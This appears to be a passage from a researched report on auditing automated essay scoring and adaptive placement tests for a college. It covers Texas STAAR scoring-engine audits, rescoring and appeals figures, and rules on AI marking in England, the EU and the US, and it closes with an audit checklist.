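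| Earlier answers on the skill | School leavers: forecast / actual | Returning adults: forecast / actual |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% / 65% | 64% / 50% |
| Three | 70% / 70% | 58% / 64% |
| Eight | 77% / 76% | 70% / 78% |

The software rates the adults 14 points too high when they arrive, then 6 and 8 points too low once they have started to remember. The low ratings would hold them back. Because the three errors average zero, an audit that combined all the answers would not detect the problem.

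The auditor should also check whether learners have the skills the test marked as mastered, by giving them a few more questions on each skill a week later. With a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.2, learners who all had the skill would get 90 per cent right. If adults get 76 per cent right, and m is the share without the skill, then 0.9(1 − m) + 0.2m = 0.76, so m is 20 per cent. Forgetting during the week could explain part of that share, so the comparison with school leavers matters more than the figure for adults alone.

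### Design choices that help

Starting every learner at the same low estimate is usually safer than guessing from their age. In the revision course, starting at 0.1 instead of 0.5 means a well-prepared learner answers only one extra question per skill. But as the earlier calculation showed, a low start does little for slow learners unless the developer also lowers the learning rate or requires more right answers.

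The college could instead show applicants a sample problem and ask whether they could solve it today. This is a better guide than age or years away. Some people will underrate themselves, so their reply should influence only the choice of the first question, not the final score. Otherwise two applicants who gave the same answers on the test could get different results because one was more confident.

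A minimum length helps protect learners from lucky guesses and bad starts. In Doroudi and Brunskill's simulation, requiring five right answers in a row instead of three cut the share of slow learners who passed without the skill from 10.3 to 0.4 per cent, but raised the number of unnecessary questions per skill from four to about ten. For a placement test, the standard error of a Rasch estimate is at best 2 divided by the square root of the number of questions, or 0.5 units after 16 questions and 0.3 after 45. Rulison and Loken found that extra length alone is not enough for someone who starts badly, so the test should also begin with a few unscored questions and allow for careless mistakes.

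To allow for forgetting, the developer can reduce L after a break. If a learner's estimate was 0.97 before the summer and the chance of forgetting over the summer is 40 per cent, the new estimate is 0.97 × 0.6, or 0.58. Two right answers then bring it back above 0.95. Because people relearn faster than they learn, the software could also use a higher learning rate for skills the learner has studied before. The college would have to estimate the chance of forgetting and the higher learning rate from its own returning students, since neither is in the studies above.

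Finally, learners need to be able to retake the test after revising. *Low-Stakes, Growth-Oriented Testing in Large-Enrollment General Chemistry 1* reports that 65 per cent of students in a university chemistry course who scored zero on their first attempt at a topic improved when they retook it. Some of that improvement is luck, because a score of zero cannot fall. Even so, a second attempt takes far less time than a term in the wrong class. The retest should use new questions and a fresh starting estimate, because if it starts from Denise's old score, her first two mistakes will count against her twice.

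## Human review, appeals and legal duties once the test is in use

Once the college's test is in use, its scores decide who gets a place. Earlier checks can only find faults that somebody thought to look for, in answers already collected, so the college still needs people who rescore some of the answers, notice when the results change, and have the power to correct a wrong score.

### Which answers go to a person

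Suppose the college gets 3,000 essays a year and the software wrongly passes or fails 120 applicants. If staff rescore a random tenth of the essays, they will find about 12 of those errors. That is enough to estimate the total, but the other roughly 108 applicants keep the wrong result.

Staff could instead rescore the 300 essays on which the software reports the lowest confidence. These might contain 60 errors, so the review would correct half of all the errors. But it would overstate the error rate, which would be 20 per cent in this group and 4 per cent across all essays. The college should do both reviews and report the results separately.

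Texas does both for STAAR. In spring 2024, people gave the final score to 28 per cent of 9.7 million answers on the reading tests, according to the Texas Education Agency's audit. The table shows the results for short answers.

| | Random sample | Low-confidence answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all short answers | 9.8% | 16.3% |
| Two human raters gave the same score | 84.8% | 78.9% |
| The engine matched the human score | 87.1% | 72.5% |

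The engine did much worse on the low-confidence answers than on the random sample, so its confidence measure picks out hard cases. On one tenth-grade question, it gave the low-confidence answers an average of 1.17 out of 2, while human raters gave them 1.41. In the random sample, the difference was only 0.03.

Reviewing low-confidence scores can still miss unfairness. A scorer that has learned to mark down informal English may do so with high confidence, so this review would not pick up those essays. Only the random sample would reveal the problem, and only if it includes enough essays from the affected group.

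Texas also sends unusual answers, such as those with a lot of slang, to expert raters (Texas Tribune, 2024). The experts nearly always gave zero to answers with too many words that were missing from the training answers, and the agency has considered giving these answers an automatic zero. On one third-grade question, though, about 1 per cent of 12,618 such answers earned a mark. Before dropping the human check, the agency should find out whether those hundred or so children were mostly English learners.

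Applicants just below the pass mark have the most to lose from a small error. From 2027–28, a Texas law, House Bill 8, requires people to rescore certain reading tests without waiting for a request. The state began in December 2025 with essays by high-school students who were one point short of the next performance level, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. Because the rescoring is automatic, students don't have to know the rules or pay a fee to benefit.

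A college that copies this policy should decide whether to rescore applicants just above the pass mark too. Suppose 200 applicants score just below the mark and 200 just above, and a second reading would change the result for 30 in each group. If staff rescore only the lower group, 30 more people pass, and 30 in the upper group keep passes they would have lost on a second reading. That may be the right choice for course placement, where wrongly failing someone sets them back a term, but it lowers the standard slightly.

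People should score each answer they review without seeing the machine's score, as raters in Texas do. Reviewers also need the authority to overrule that score.

### Watching for change

Scores can drift because the model, the applicants or the raters change. The college can tell these causes apart with the fixed set of human-scored essays described earlier. Staff rescore those essays with the current software and ask current raters to score a sample blind.

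| Software's scores on old essays | Raters' scores on old essays | Likely cause of a new gap |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Same | The supplier changed the model |
| Same | Changed | The raters have become stricter or more lenient |
| Same | Same | New applicants or new questions |

The college also has to check scoring errors for each group separately. If the software scores returning adults 0.2 points too low and everyone else correctly, the average error is 0.02 points when returning adults make up 10 per cent of applicants. If their share rises to 30 per cent, the average error is still only 0.06 points, though three times as many people lose marks.

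At a small college, the results of a weekly check are mostly noise. With the spread of scoring errors assumed earlier, 50 double-scored essays give a margin of error of about 0.17 points, and 200 give about 0.09. A monthly or termly check is more useful, with another after every software change.

Texas monitors its scoring engine daily during testing. If the engine stops matching human scores closely enough, staff pause scoring, retrain it and rescore every affected answer, the agency told The Austin Chronicle. Developers also retrain each model on answers from the live test, since these can differ from the earlier trial answers.

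Retraining has to wait for human scores, and in 2024 developers had only the first scores to come in, which for the tenth-grade essay covered 6 per cent of the random sample. On one third-grade question, the engine's scores were 0.06 standard deviations above human scores in the early answers held back for checking, but 0.13 above in the full random sample. Early answers may come from schools that tested first, so developers should repeat the check once all the human scores are in.

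### What the Texas rescoring figures show

Texas received 2,758 requests to rescore written answers on its reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026), a reprint of Menchaca's Texas Tribune report. Reviewers raised more than 13,300 scores in 2026, and the automated scoring engine had given 58 per cent of the original scores.

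Scores rose in 21 per cent of the requests, equivalent to about 0.4 per cent of the 3.2 million students who took the tests. Neither figure is the engine's error rate.

As with the speaking test, schools choose which answers to send, and the $50 fee for an unchanged score leads them to pick ones that look underscored. Allison Matney of the Texas Center for School Accountability attributes the growth in requests to superintendents hearing about the process from each other and from the media, though it could also mean that scoring got worse. The success rate, which was about 28 per cent in the middle of the 2025 reviews, fell as more schools joined, which fits Matney's explanation.

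Scores can rise on review but never fall, so ordinary disagreement between raters looks like the correction of errors. In the 2024 audit, two raters gave the same score to about 76 per cent of answers to two-point questions. If the second rater's score is higher in half of the other cases, then rescoring a random set of these answers would raise the scores of about 12 per cent of them, even if the first scores were right on average.

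People, rather than the engine, had first scored many of the answers. If they had scored 28 per cent of the answers sent for review, the same share as for all answers in 2024, reviewers raised about 17 per cent of the engine's scores and 31 per cent of the human ones. The human figure may be higher because people score the borderline answers, and schools may not have sent in a typical mix.

Something probably went wrong with the scoring of third-grade STAAR tests in Texas in 2025, though it is unclear from the figures whether people or the scoring engine caused it. Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring and 85 per cent received a higher score, according to News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). In nearly 40 per cent of cases the score rose by at least 4 points out of 10. About 70 per cent of the third-grade tests submitted statewide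 went up, compared with 35 per cent of Dallas's requests across all grades. Selective requests and ordinary disagreement between scorers could produce many small increases, but are unlikely to produce so many large ones.

The same summer, a Texas court ruled against school districts that had challenged the state's use of automated scoring. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that a rescore shows whether the engine's score matched a person's, but not which score was right. That is correct for a single answer, but the state could settle the question for a whole grade by having a panel rescore a random sample blind.

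The spring 2024 audit used a random sample. The average differences between human and machine scores were small for every student group, but the differences varied more on individual questions. For the language mark on the third-grade essay, the engine's scores were lower than human raters' by 0.15 standard deviations for white pupils and by 0.08 for English learners and poorer pupils. One likely reason is that the engine gave full marks to only 9 per cent of essays, while human raters gave them to 16 per cent, which lowers the scores of high-scoring groups most. A similar audit of the 2026 test would be far better evidence about fairness than the number of rescoring requests.

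### Who asks for a review, and what it changes

Parents can ask for a rescore, but the district has to submit the request. In 2025, Dallas submitted 5,420 tests, and about 3,500 scores did not change. At $50 for each unchanged score, the district paid roughly $176,000, or $93 for every score that rose. The principal of one Dallas high school, where most families have low incomes, doubted that parents would risk $50 themselves. The district took that risk for them, and 22 of the school's 59 submitted tests came back higher. Seven students went from failing to passing English, and some of them no longer had to take a remedial class.

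A student whose score is equally wrong gets no review if their district does not submit requests. The published totals do not break requests down by family income, first language or English-learner status, so nobody outside the agency can tell whether appeals are narrowing or widening the gaps between groups.

Rescoring also affects schools, since Texas bases its A to F ratings largely on STAAR. After Arlington asked for rescoring, 38 of its campuses received higher scores in December 2025, and some rose from F to D. According to ESC Region 13's *STAAR and AI*, a late request can raise the student's score but not the school's rating. The state can take over a district if one campus fails five years in a row, so schools have strong reasons, largely unrelated to any one child, to request reviews.

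A separate review in 2026 helped about twice as many students without anyone having to appeal. The Texas Tribune reports that content experts checked answers of a word or short phrase and gave extra credit to about 27,200 students. This raised the A to F ratings of nine campuses and five districts. The scoring engine had not marked any of these answers. The errors came from fixed answer keys, which might, for example, reject "ferst" for "first". A list of accepted answers can therefore penalise spelling on a question that tests something else, so a college should review its answer keys as carefully as its essay scorer.

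### How a learner can contest a score

Suppose the software gives Denise's essay 3.7 and the pass mark is 4. When the college sends her result, it should tell her that software scored the essay, how far she was from the pass mark, and how to ask for a review before the course fills up. The first review should be free. If the college is worried about getting too many requests, it can limit each applicant to one per test, which discourages frivolous requests without favouring people who have money.

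Two raters who have not seen the essay then score it without knowing the first score or her reason for appealing. If both give it a 4, she passes. She should get the new scores for each criterion and a short explanation in time to start the course.

The college has to decide whether a review can lower a score. Anxious applicants will not ask for a review that can, but if scores can only rise, the college's records will show only increases, as in Texas. A good compromise is to keep the applicant's original score when a review produces a lower one, and record the lower score for the audit. Texas could do the same and publish how many rescored answers would have received lower scores.

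Some complaints need a remedy other than rescoring. If Linh did not understand the word "waives", reviewers should look at the test item. If an adaptive test stopped after two early mistakes, or a recording failed, the applicant needs a new test. If an appeal exposes a fault that affected other applicants, staff should find and correct their scores too, even if they never complained.

Every year the college should publish:

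- the average difference between human and machine scores for each group, with the number of essays behind it
- how many answers got an automatic zero, by group
- the share of scores that people reviewed, and why those answers went to a person
- appeals by group, with the numbers raised, unchanged and lower on the second reading
- the date of every change to the model, prompt or scoring guide

It should leave out results for groups small enough to identify someone, but still check them internally.

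### The law in England

Ofqual, which regulates school and vocational qualifications in England, told exam boards in September 2023 that AI may not be the sole marker of a student's work. Ofqual (2024) explained that its rules require human judgement in marking, and that it considered the risk of bias, error and unexplained marks too high for such important exams. The rule depends on the definition of an assessor as a person, according to Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, and it also applies when a college marks the work itself. Ofqual's policy does not count software as AI if it follows a fixed marking scheme set by experts and cannot adapt beyond it.

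*Principles of AI use in marking*, Joanna Williamson's January 2026 working paper for Ofqual, confirmed that using AI alone to decide a mark breaks the rules. AI may still help to check human marking, and Ofqual encourages research on this. The paper leaves open how much human involvement is enough. A person could mark every answer a second time, mark only some of them, or just watch the statistics. Watching the statistics would be cheapest, but it is hard to see how someone who never reads an answer has judged it.

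Ofqual published a new version of its AI policy on 16 July 2026, with more emphasis on safe innovation and growth. The new version still does not seem to allow AI to mark alone. *The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment*, from RM, which sells marking software, says that some countries want to adopt AI marking faster than Ofqual's requirements appear to allow. An exam board should check the July wording before it designs a system around a particular level of human review.

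### The law in the European Union

The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it decides admissions, evaluates learning outcomes or judges what level of education someone should receive. The college's placement test would do all three. High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.

Those duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains. A system already on the market by then has to comply only if its maker substantially modifies it afterwards, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030. Suppliers often retrain scoring models, so much will depend on whether retraining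 counts as a substantial modification.

The amendments also let more organisations use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, which previously only providers of high-risk systems could do. They may do so only when strictly necessary, after considering whether ordinary or synthetic data would be enough. They must also disguise identities, restrict access and delete the data on time. The permission matters most for data on ethnicity and disability. Age, first language and years since education are not in the EU's special categories of data, so a college can study them under the ordinary data-protection rules. According to Orrick, the amendment permits bias checks but does not require them.

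### The law and professional standards in the United States

American learners rely mostly on general civil-rights laws. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, and Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act does the same for disability. The Age Discrimination Act of 1975 covers age, with some exceptions. Denise, who is 33, could therefore complain of age discrimination, but no federal law specifically protects people who have been out of education for fifteen years.

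Audit evidence may not be enough to win a case. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that individuals can sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination. In April 2025, the president ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases that rest on unequal effects alone. A learner now has a weak federal case if she can show only that a scorer gives her group lower marks, even if the statistics are strong.

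State laws on AI discrimination vary. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars using AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully, but under the Act unequal effects alone do not prove intent. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that covers decisions about education, but legislators later postponed it, so colleges there need to check the current rules.

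Professional standards go further than these laws. Three American research and professional bodies jointly wrote the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The *Testing Standards* page of NCME, one of the three, lists the 2014 edition as the latest and gives no date for a replacement. That edition added a chapter on fairness for all test takers. It also discusses the conflict between suppliers who keep their algorithms secret and users who need to evaluate them, but it predates the use of large language models in scoring. A college can make the Standards binding on a supplier by writing them into the contract, which can also give the college the right to test the scorer on its own essays.

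### The case for automation and the case for human marking

Cost is the strongest argument for automated scoring. Texas says it employed almost 10,000 fewer scorers in 2024 than in 2023 and saved about $9.8 million. The Texas Tribune reported a smaller drop, from about 6,000 temporary scorers to fewer than 2,000. The spring reading tests alone produced 9.7 million answers, so the saving is at most about a dollar an answer. Automation also gets results to schools sooner.

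The evidence on consistency is good for trained engines and weaker for chatbots. Williamson notes that a trained engine always gives the same answer the same mark, while a large language model may not. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* points out that people get tired and drift from the marking guide. In Texas, the engine matched human scores on short answers slightly more often than two people matched each other. That comparison slightly favours the engine, because experts had settled some of the human disagreements before the engine's scores were compared with the human scores.

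The association, an industry body, also cites a project in which AI agreed with benchmark marks on more than 91 per cent of answers. An overall rate of 91 per cent could include much lower agreement for some learners, for example if agreement were 95 per cent for nine learners in ten and 55 per cent for the rest.

A consistent scorer also repeats its mistakes. Human raters' random errors mostly cancel out over many essays, but a machine that takes 0.1 points off every informal essay always harms the same kind of learner.

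Arguments for human marking often concern trust and responsibility more than accuracy. Ofqual's view, set out in Tes, is that students legitimately expect trained examiners to judge their work. Students tend to oppose AI marking strongly, according to Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026). A former Texas scorer told The Austin Chronicle that a scoring engine would mark flowery or unusual writing lower than it deserves. That is one person's opinion, but the audit's finding on top marks in third grade makes it plausible.

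Williamson's more practical worry is that examiners may lose their expertise if they mark less. This would also weaken automated scoring, because developers need good human scores to train and check it. Williamson concludes that the evidence does not yet support AI marking of important exams in general, and that each qualification needs evidence of its own. That seems right, since the results in earlier sections varied so much between tests and models.

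Automated scoring may not save a small college enough staff time to justify the work of running it. Reading 3,000 essays once, at ten minutes each, takes 500 hours. With automation, staff would still read 300 random essays twice, 300 low-confidence essays once and perhaps 600 near the pass mark once. That is 1,500 readings, or 250 hours, plus the time needed to set up and audit the software and handle appeals. Texas can spread that extra work over millions of essays. The college might do better to have people score the essays and use software only to flag scores that look wrong.

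### A one-page audit record

If the college uses automation, it should keep a dated record like the one below and name a person with the authority to suspend the test. Missing evidence should count as a failure, because a group that nobody checked may be losing marks.

| Question | Evidence required | Result that should stop use |
|---|---|---|
| What does the score measure, and what will it decide? | A written claim and a list of each item's demands | The score decides something the claim does not cover |
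| Do items treat equally able people alike? | DIF results by group, with sample sizes and the reason for keeping any flagged item | An item with large, unexplained DIF still counts |
| Does the scorer treat equally good answers alike? | Blind human scores for a random sample from each group | A group's scores are off by more than 0.10 standard deviations, and a second sample confirms it |
| Who loses a pass? | Learners in each group whom people would pass and the machine fails | One group loses passes clearly more often than others |
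| Are automatic zeros right? | A human check of zeros and blank transcripts, by group | Valid answers from one group regularly get zero |
| Can a learner recover from a bad start? | Scripted answers, and forecasts compared with results at each stage | An able learner cannot pass after two early mistakes |
| Is human review real? | Review rates by group, and how often reviewers change a score | Reviewers see the machine's score first or cannot overrule it |
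| Has anything changed? | Results on the fixed essays for every version | A new version is scoring applicants without this check |
| Can learners contest a score? | Appeals and outcomes by group, including lower second readings | Learners have no affordable appeal, or staff leave a known fault uncorrected |
| Is the use legal? | The rules that apply, their dates and the person responsible | The law requires a human marker and there is none |
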